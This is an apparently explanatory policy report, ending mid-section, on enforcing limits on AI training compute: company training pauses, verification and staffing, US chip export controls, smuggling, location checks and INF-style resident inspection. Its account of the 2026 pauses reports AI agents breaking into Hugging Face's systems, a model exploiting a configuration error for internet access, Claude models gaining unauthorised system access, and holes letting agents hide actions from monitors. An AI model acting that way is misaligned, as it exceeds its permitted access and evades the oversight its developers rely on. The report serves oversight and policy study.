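# Enforcing Limits on AI Compute over Months

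## What a compute limit is and what months of enforcement require

A compute limit is a rule that caps the computation used to train AI systems or requires approval for it. Some versions cap the number of AI chips that one party may hold or run. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the largest training runs take well over 10^25 of them. Supporters want to slow the development of AI systems that people might be unable to control. For as long as a limit lasts, it needs some staff to gather evidence on whether the parties comply (verification) and others to prevent, stop or penalise violations (enforcement). No treaty limits AI compute today. The closest existing rules are United States export controls, which deny advanced chips to some countries but do not cap the computation used for training.

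### The training pauses of 2026

So far, AI companies have stopped training only voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, did so several times in 2026.

OpenAI's pauses began in the summer, after agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The company held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits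 Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI counted the pause as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic started earlier. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, because it was producing them faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, its staff flagged more than 10% of them for faults. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations, and it paused cyber evaluations and the riskier training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both episodes. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the newest pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the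 Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from very large bodies of text) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | Outside check on the pause | Source |
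| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | None named | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | None named | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August; start date not given | None named | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Length not given; over by 31 August | None named | Anthropic |
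| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | None named | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | None named | The Tribune |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | None named | StanislavKrym |

Outsiders examined related matters, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named anyone responsible for confirming that a particular run had stopped and stayed stopped. OpenAI (2026), in its running notice on the Hugging Face incident, named the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as reviewers of what its agents had done. Anthropic planned a METR review of its own incidents, and in October it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and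 postponed training a new AI model* (2026). METR and Redwood also found holes in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the holes affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the patches.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, complains about the November delay that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and nobody outside will see when pretraining begins. That seems right. The post also supplies the best evidence that there was a delay. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there is decent reason to believe that Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus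 doesn't include the exact dates or what ran on the chips in the meantime.

What the chips were running matters, because a data centre can stay busy during a pause in one kind of training. While OpenAI held back its largest run, it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. An observer with a satellite photograph or a power meter reading would probably have seen a site operating normally.

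The only joint commitment of the period is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and states no penalties, even for a company that ignores its auditor. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, as Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

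Governments have agreed on even less with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before the two presidents met in China that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described no limit on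 training and no way to check one, and Trump declared in the same period that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Why compute is the usual object of control

A limit could apply to a model's capability instead of its compute. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart a superintelligent system may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both ideas require testing a model's capability, which a developer can do only after at least part of the training is over.

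An inspector can bound compute in advance. The size of a training run is

C = n × f × u × t

where C is the total FLOP, n the number of chips, f the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u the share of that peak which training achieves in practice, and t the running time in seconds. Someone who knows only how many chips a site holds, and of what model, can set u to 1 and get a ceiling on any run there over a given period, without seeing a line of code.

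AI chips are physical objects that are relatively easy to count. A handful of companies design the high-end ones, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, so a register could start by recording chips as they leave the factory. The chips also have to be housed together in large numbers, with enough power and cooling to run them. An Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, draws about 700 watts. Assuming that servers and cooling double that, 10,000 of them need 14 megawatts, enough to meet the average demand of more than 10,000 American homes. A laboratory can modify a pathogen's genome on a bench without comparable space, power or cooling.

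Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and his co-authors set the threshold for checking at the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It deliberately excludes smaller-scale activity, partly to limit how much private information the checks expose, so a run on a few hundred chips falls outside the system. If developers learn to do with hundreds of chips what once took thousands, the threshold will have to be lowered, and more sites will need checking.

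A compute limit is also a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an inspector establishes that a model took fewer than X operations to train, somebody still has to show that a cap at X addresses the risk that motivated it. The case for using compute as the proxy is that inspectors can check it, so without good checks there is not much reason to choose it.

### From declaration to response

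Enforcing a limit takes four steps, and different people usually carry them out.

Enforcement begins with each party declaring what chips it has, where they are and what they are being used for. One draft treaty sets thresholds, in FLOP and in numbers of chips, above which such duties apply.

Verification then has to establish whether the declared uses are what the party claims and whether the party left anything undeclared. Baker and colleagues divide each question in two. For declared uses, the checker must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the party claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, the checker must account for everything the known data centres did. The checker must also establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work,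 which even perfect knowledge of the declared sites would not show.

They propose six sources of evidence, largely independent of one another:

- security features inside the chip, which log what it does;
- taps on the network, which intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chip, which record such things as power use, so that analysts can compare the total with the declared work;
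- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

According to the paper, states could eventually build a full version of any one of these layers that could verify compliance alone. Until research on the technical layers makes substantial progress, though, a determined cheat could probably get round them. The layers that rely on people would be ready sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A limit that had to start next year would therefore rely mostly on people.

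The third step is a finding, in which someone must decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. Evidence is often ambiguous, and a party under suspicion may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a procedural violation, so that inspectors don't have to prove what they were kept from seeing. OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar effect for its internal monitoring. If its teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A company can adopt such a rule on its own, but two rival states would have to agree in advance that doubt is enough to stop a project worth billions of dollars, and either seems unlikely to sign without a long list of exceptions.

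The last step is the response, which may range from refusing a licence to imposing sanctions or using force. Some designs combine verification and response, so that a chip that fails a check stops working. Baker and colleagues are wary of this because whoever controls the check then controls the chips. They would require several parties to approve any such action.

In the company pauses, one organisation took all four steps. Anthropic declared the delay, judges whether its safety work is good enough, and says it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied in January. This arrangement is quick and takes few resources, but it works only while the company wants it to.

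### Three clocks

Whether an arrangement can work depends on how long a violation takes, how long it takes to detect it and reach a decision, and how long the arrangement has to last.

The formula above rearranges to give the time a violation takes (its breakout time) as t = C / (n × f × u). Suppose a forbidden run uses 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, on H100 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. The run takes about 19 months with 500 chips, 58 days with 5,000 and 6 days with 50,000. These are estimates, and real runs lose time to failures and restarts, but breakout time still shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of chips grows. A party allowed to keep more chips for permitted work would therefore give less warning if it diverted them to a forbidden run.

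Detection and decision have to fit within that time, with enough left for the response to take effect. Suppose inspectors visit each site every 30 days, and a violator starts a run the day after they leave. At a site with 5,000 chips, the next visit falls roughly halfway through the run, which leaves about four weeks to reach a finding and respond. At a site with 50,000 chips, the run ends more than three weeks before the inspectors return. By then the product is a file that the violator can copy. Penalties may still deter the next attempt, but they cannot undo this one. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, by resident inspectors or instruments, not just monthly visits.

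The companies' experience suggests how fast detection can be at best. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something worrying, and its teams then have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity. The target is therefore about an hour for one company with full access to its own machines, and the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it watches. Detection was slower before this system existed. The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

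An alarm is also not enough by itself, because the people reviewing it can wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. These reviewers worked for the company and had no diplomatic reasons to ignore a warning. An international body would have slower access, and its members would have a stake in what it concluded.

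People disagree most about how long the regime must last. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait after training each frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as UNN reported. He calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

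Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the same American lead over China but reaches a different conclusion. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would use it up before the safety work was done, and an international agreement is probably necessary. The disagreement depends on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligent AI that reliably does what people intend. If a year or two is enough, the companies and one government might manage with delays that fit inside the American lead. If Lifland is right, inspectors would have to be on site for years, in countries that do not trust each other, and most of the original staff would be replaced before the work ended.

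### How many people one site takes

Continuous monitoring by people means posts, positions that somebody must fill at every hour of the day and night. The number of people whom an inspectorate has to employ to fill them is

N = S × p × (168 / h) × r

Here S is the number of sites, p is the number of posts at each site, h is the number of hours one person works per week while deployed, and 168 is the number of hours in a week. The rotation factor, r, is the number of people the force must employ for each person deployed, to allow for leave, training and time at home.

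A data centre might have two posts staffed around the clock, with one person watching the cameras and instruments and another at the door where hardware enters and leaves. If each person works 40 of the week's 168 hours, each post needs 168 / 40 = 4.2 people, and the two need 8.4. With r = 2 the total is 16.8, so an inspectorate employs about 17 people to keep two on watch. Ten such sites need 168 people, and a hundred need 1,680.

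A check that lasted only two weeks could run with r = 1, because the same people could stay for all of it. The total staff would then be 8.4, half of what enforcement over months requires.

The value r = 2 is an assumption, and it is probably too low for long postings in a foreign and perhaps unfriendly country. If people alternate between site and home, r is 1 plus the ratio of time away from the site to time on it, so r = 2 describes a month on and a month off. A year on site followed by two years of leave, training and other duties gives r = 3, and the same data centre then needs 25.2 people. When the US Congressional Budget Office analysed in 2003 how large an occupation of Iraq the American military could sustain, the answer depended heavily on how many units had to be at home, recovering and training, for each unit in the country. The literature on AI verification rarely gives any staffing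 figure, let alone a rotation factor.

Longer shifts reduce the number of staff needed. At 60 hours a week, the example falls from 16.8 people to 11.2, which saves money but makes it harder for inspectors to stay attentive overnight. The formula also leaves out turnover. If the average inspector stays three years (again an assumption), a site with 17 staff has to recruit and train five or six people a year to keep its numbers level. These recruits need enough technical knowledge to notice when a rack of chips is behaving unusually, and AI companies want to hire the same people. When Anthropic decided in April to harden its own defences, it moved roughly 150 product engineers, enough to staff the watch at about nine sites, onto security, reliability and privacy work. Most of its teams had finished that work by early summer.

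The formula counts only the people on watch at known sites. It leaves out data analysts, interpreters, managers, and the teams on standby for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites. It also leaves out the people who search for hidden capacity, meaning chips outside declared and monitored sites. The number of searchers needed depends on the size of the territory and the quality of the intelligence, and adding inspectors at declared sites does little to reduce it.

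## United States export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls, imposed without China's agreement, are the longest-running limit on AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and investigates violations. It does the same for other American goods with both civilian and military uses, so its staff divide their time between AI chips and many other products, from microelectronics to design software.

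### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule stopped sales to China of chips above set performance thresholds. Nvidia designed reduced versions that stayed within the thresholds, and BIS rewrote them in October 2023 to cover those chips too. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally rescinded most of it only eighteen months later, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

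In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, which halted sales, but in July it said it would grant licences. In early August Nvidia and AMD negotiated a deal that let them sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the value of the sales, according to etn.se's *America First för AI-chip*.

The next reversal concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and on 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, which let the government collect a 25% tariff on them.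 Some researchers estimated that these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would probably make that year.

Hardly any of the approved chips reached China at first. By 11 May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government was holding back imports to steer the country's companies towards domestic chips.

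Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because at an assumed $25,000 per chip, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

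The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had often been able to rent time on them in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of peak speed, adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the same assumptions as before, 750 H100s would need about 13 months for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to rule out a fast run at a single site.

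The threshold may not work as well when a customer splits its work among unconnected data centres, because the rule only adds together the capacity of linked ones. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened pointed out that if developers can split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold may have to be ten times lower. Many more ordinary customers would then come under scrutiny.

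The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### From licence to prosecution

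Enforcement starts with the licence application. For an H200 sale, the exporter must identify the final users, restrict resale and disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS staff then judge whether the answers are credible. They approved about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers. Some of these companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

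BIS can send an officer abroad to inspect exported goods, which is called an "end-use check". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. An analyst uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick a risky shipment. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit through the US embassy. The officer looks for the goods, asks what they are for and writes a report. The analyst then proposes a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified (meaning that the officer could not complete the check), and a supervisor makes the final decision. BIS is supposed to put the buyer on a watch list and open an investigation if the rating is unfavourable, and at least to put the buyer on the list if it is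 unverified.

This is much weaker than a challenge inspection, because the host usually knows the officer is coming. Even a favourable result shows only that the chips were in the right building on the day of the visit.

BIS often failed to act on what its officers found. Of the buyers in 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, analysts took more than a year to add 23 to the watch list and never added 15. For China, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 checks from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in the case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned about these problems from the auditors, partly because their software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check.

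BIS defended its Russia programme by saying that nearly 20% of the checks had unfavourable outcomes, which it took as evidence that it was targeting its checks well. Officers rated 38 of the 676 checks unfavourable, which is less than 6%, so the 20% figure is correct only if unverified checks also count as unfavourable.

A failed check, a tip or an intelligence report can lead to an investigation. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Russia audit. In the two years under review, it opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus and closed seven. A large training run can finish within two months, so at this pace BIS can punish a violator but is unlikely to interrupt the run.

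In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill meant to bring in more tips. It would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Because the deadline would apply only to opening investigations, it would not directly address the backlog in finishing them.

American agents can recover the chips only by seizing the shipment, and they can usually do that only before it leaves the country or with a foreign government's help. Once the chips are abroad, agents can still pursue the money. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reports that BIS cases brought in more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures in fiscal year 2025, but that figure covers all controlled goods, not just chips.

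The largest prosecution for chip smuggling began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, allegedly through Southeast Asia. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also mentions a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The charges in both cases are unproven.

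The US government can take a long time to act against a company it already suspects, as it did with Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues cite, the agents stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, about a year after the case went to Justice, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods. Less than a month earlier, the newspaper had reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset.

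BIS's largest recent penalties have been for products other than AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chip-making equipment, and Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over design software. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Prison and forfeiture aside, a fine of twice the goods' value deters a smuggler only if the chance of getting caught is above m / 2, where m is the smuggler's profit as a share of that value. At a 50% profit, the chance must exceed one in four, which is hard to achieve for an agency that opens far more cases than it closes. The threat of prison probably deters individuals more than a fine does, provided they are somewhere the United States can arrest them.

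### Inspectors against chips

BIS grew slowly for most of the last decade. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. About 60% of the increase in funding came in 2022 and 2023, just as the chip controls began, but BIS spent most of it on the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for securing American technology supply chains.

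The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal year 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress gave it $235 million, still a large increase for enforcement, which had run on $87 million the year before. The administration then asked for almost twice as much for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Kessler gave Congress the figures for the enforcement unit in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

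| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of BIS | $235 million | $450 million | Torres |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million | Kessler |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 | Kessler |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 | Kessler |

The overseas staff had already grown. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. Kessler said in July 2026 that the enforcement unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger", but his request would slightly more than double it.

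Officers conducted 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 1,500 a year. In China and Hong Kong, they did 62 checks on shipped goods in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The United States sent about 1.8 million exports there in 2024, so officers checked roughly one in ten thousand. BIS objects to this kind of comparison because most exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. The objection is fair, but BIS also declined the inspector general's request to determine how many risky shipments it should check. It argued that a target would push staff to put the number of checks ahead of thorough reviews.

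A comparison with chips alone is more useful. BIS had approved 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. If the buyers housed them in groups of 10,000, there would be 88 sites, and monthly visits to each would total 1,056 a year. That is six times the number of checks in China and Hong Kong in 2024 and about 70% of BIS's checks worldwide. The 25 officials overseas could just about manage 42 visits each if they did nothing else. But 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and the H200 has the same peak speed, so a violator who started after one visit could finish by the next.

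Continuous monitoring would take far more people, and China would also have to let them in. At the earlier estimate of about 17 staff per site, 88 sites would need about 1,480 people, which is five times the present enforcement unit and more than twice the one Kessler requested. These estimates depend heavily on the size of the sites. If each held 50,000 chips, there would be only 18 sites, and monitoring them would take about 300 people, roughly the whole present enforcement unit.

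### How many chips leaked

Any estimate of chip smuggling has to start from the networks that have been detected. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the informant bill, says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, which implies a total of at least $800 million. Assuming that a restricted chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, this comes to 20,000 chips. Prosecutors in the March 2026 case allege "billions", so at least $2 billion, or 50,000 chips at the same price. That case may overlap with the eight networks. Known or alleged smuggling therefore comes to between 20,000 and 70,000 chips over several years.

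The assumed price could be too high or too low. If smugglers charge twice as much, the range falls to between 10,000 and 35,000 chips. Undiscovered smuggling networks are a larger source of uncertainty and could make the true number several times higher. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Even the low figure matters for a compute limit. If one developer gathered 20,000 H100s at a single site, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. Smugglers have probably scattered their deliveries among many buyers, so the total is less useful for estimating the largest possible run than it seems.

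### What a chip's location can show

Software that reports where a chip is could take over some of the work of inspectors. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a method based on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. The server measures the time this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

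d ≤ v × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can slow the answer down but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A late reply could come from a distant chip or from a congested network.

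In practice, the method locates a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is usually enough to identify the country, except near a border. It works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it gives little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or it may have broken down. Tang and Tran therefore see location checks as a way to decide where to send investigators, and Avellar suggests using them to trigger video or on-site inspections. When Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026, Nvidia's own location software seemed to cover only Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, so it would not have covered the H200s approved for China.

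A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the check even if a Chinese company rents it for a training run. The November 2026 rule addresses this with licences and customer checks, which officials will have to enforce with little help from the hardware.

The Chip Security Act would make some version of these checks compulsory by directing the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half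 a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became much weaker on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software.

### Did the controls fail?

The case that the export controls failed rests on evidence that Chinese developers got access to restricted chips. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a more recent study, which found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwells to be sold to China. The study is good evidence that the developers had access to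 the hardware, but it doesn't establish smuggling, because Blackwells rented in Malaysia would leave the same patterns as Blackwells smuggled into China.

Renting may well have undermined the controls more than smuggling did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year. Some of that loss would come from other customers in the five countries that now need licences, but known smuggling amounts to a few billion dollars over several years, so the rented capacity was probably much larger. No rule dealt directly with renting until November, although Morrison Foerster reports that BIS now makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

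Supporters of the controls can answer that the chips came late and cost more. When the November rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". The controls may explain some of the American lead over Chinese models, but it is impossible to say how much, because there is no China with free access to chips to compare against. It is harder still to judge because Beijing has left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it is either less short of compute than American officials think or willing to accept a delay to build its own industry.

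Which reading is right depends on the purpose of the controls, and Tang and Tran find that the US government has not settled on one. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers some months behind, the controls look like a modest success, since smuggling and renting both add cost and risk. A treaty that capped training would need much stricter controls because it would have to stop particular training runs. A leak of 20,000 chips is tolerable when the aim is delay, but it could be enough for a forbidden run.

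Policy changes seem to have weakened the controls more than understaffing did. BIS approved 880,000 chips for China in a few months, at least twelve times the estimate of known smuggling. Far fewer arrived, but Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. Even so, Nvidia's licensed sales in a single quarter, around 96,000 chips at the assumed price, exceeded the entire smuggling estimate. More agents could not have stopped these sales, which were legal, or enforced the AI Diffusion Rule after the administration dropped it.

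Understaffing also did damage. It probably contributed to the slow investigations, and BIS blamed a heavy workload for the late and missing watch-list entries in its Russia programme. The inspector general put more weight on poor supervision and old software, which hiring more agents alone would not fix. Staffing is also partly a policy matter, since Congress chose to give BIS $68 million less than it asked for in 2026.

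Policy can tighten as quickly as it loosens. The rule on rented computing, the listing of Megaspeed and the deal to put chip restrictions in the defence bill all came within five weeks of the first newspaper report about the former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rental rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Congress now wants to take some control over chip sales away from the administration. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, even if the president wanted to allow them.

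## Resident inspectors at missile factories, 1988 to 2001

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, let each country station inspectors at a factory in the other. Up to 30 Americans lived at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, and watched what went in and out. A Soviet team watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both stations opened in July 1988, and the right to keep them ran out on 31 May 2001. US officers cannot monitor a Chinese data centre this way, because China never agreed to the American chip controls.

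The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not ban the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that Votkinsk still assembled. The two had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history. Satellites would have had great trouble telling them apart, so the United States wanted inspectors at the plant's gate. Soviet inspectors at Magna had much less to check, because the plant there had stopped making motors for the banned American Pershing II a year before they arrived.

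### Thirty people at the gate

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allowed each side 30 resident inspectors at a time, chosen from a list of at most 200 people. The host had 20 days to reject anyone on the list, and the inspecting side paid for its inspectors' stay.

The first teams were smaller, with 24 Americans and 22 Soviets. By 1991 the American station was full. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a letter in which Phyllis Sanders, a nurse there, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and the Soviets often refused. When they did leave, an escort went with them.

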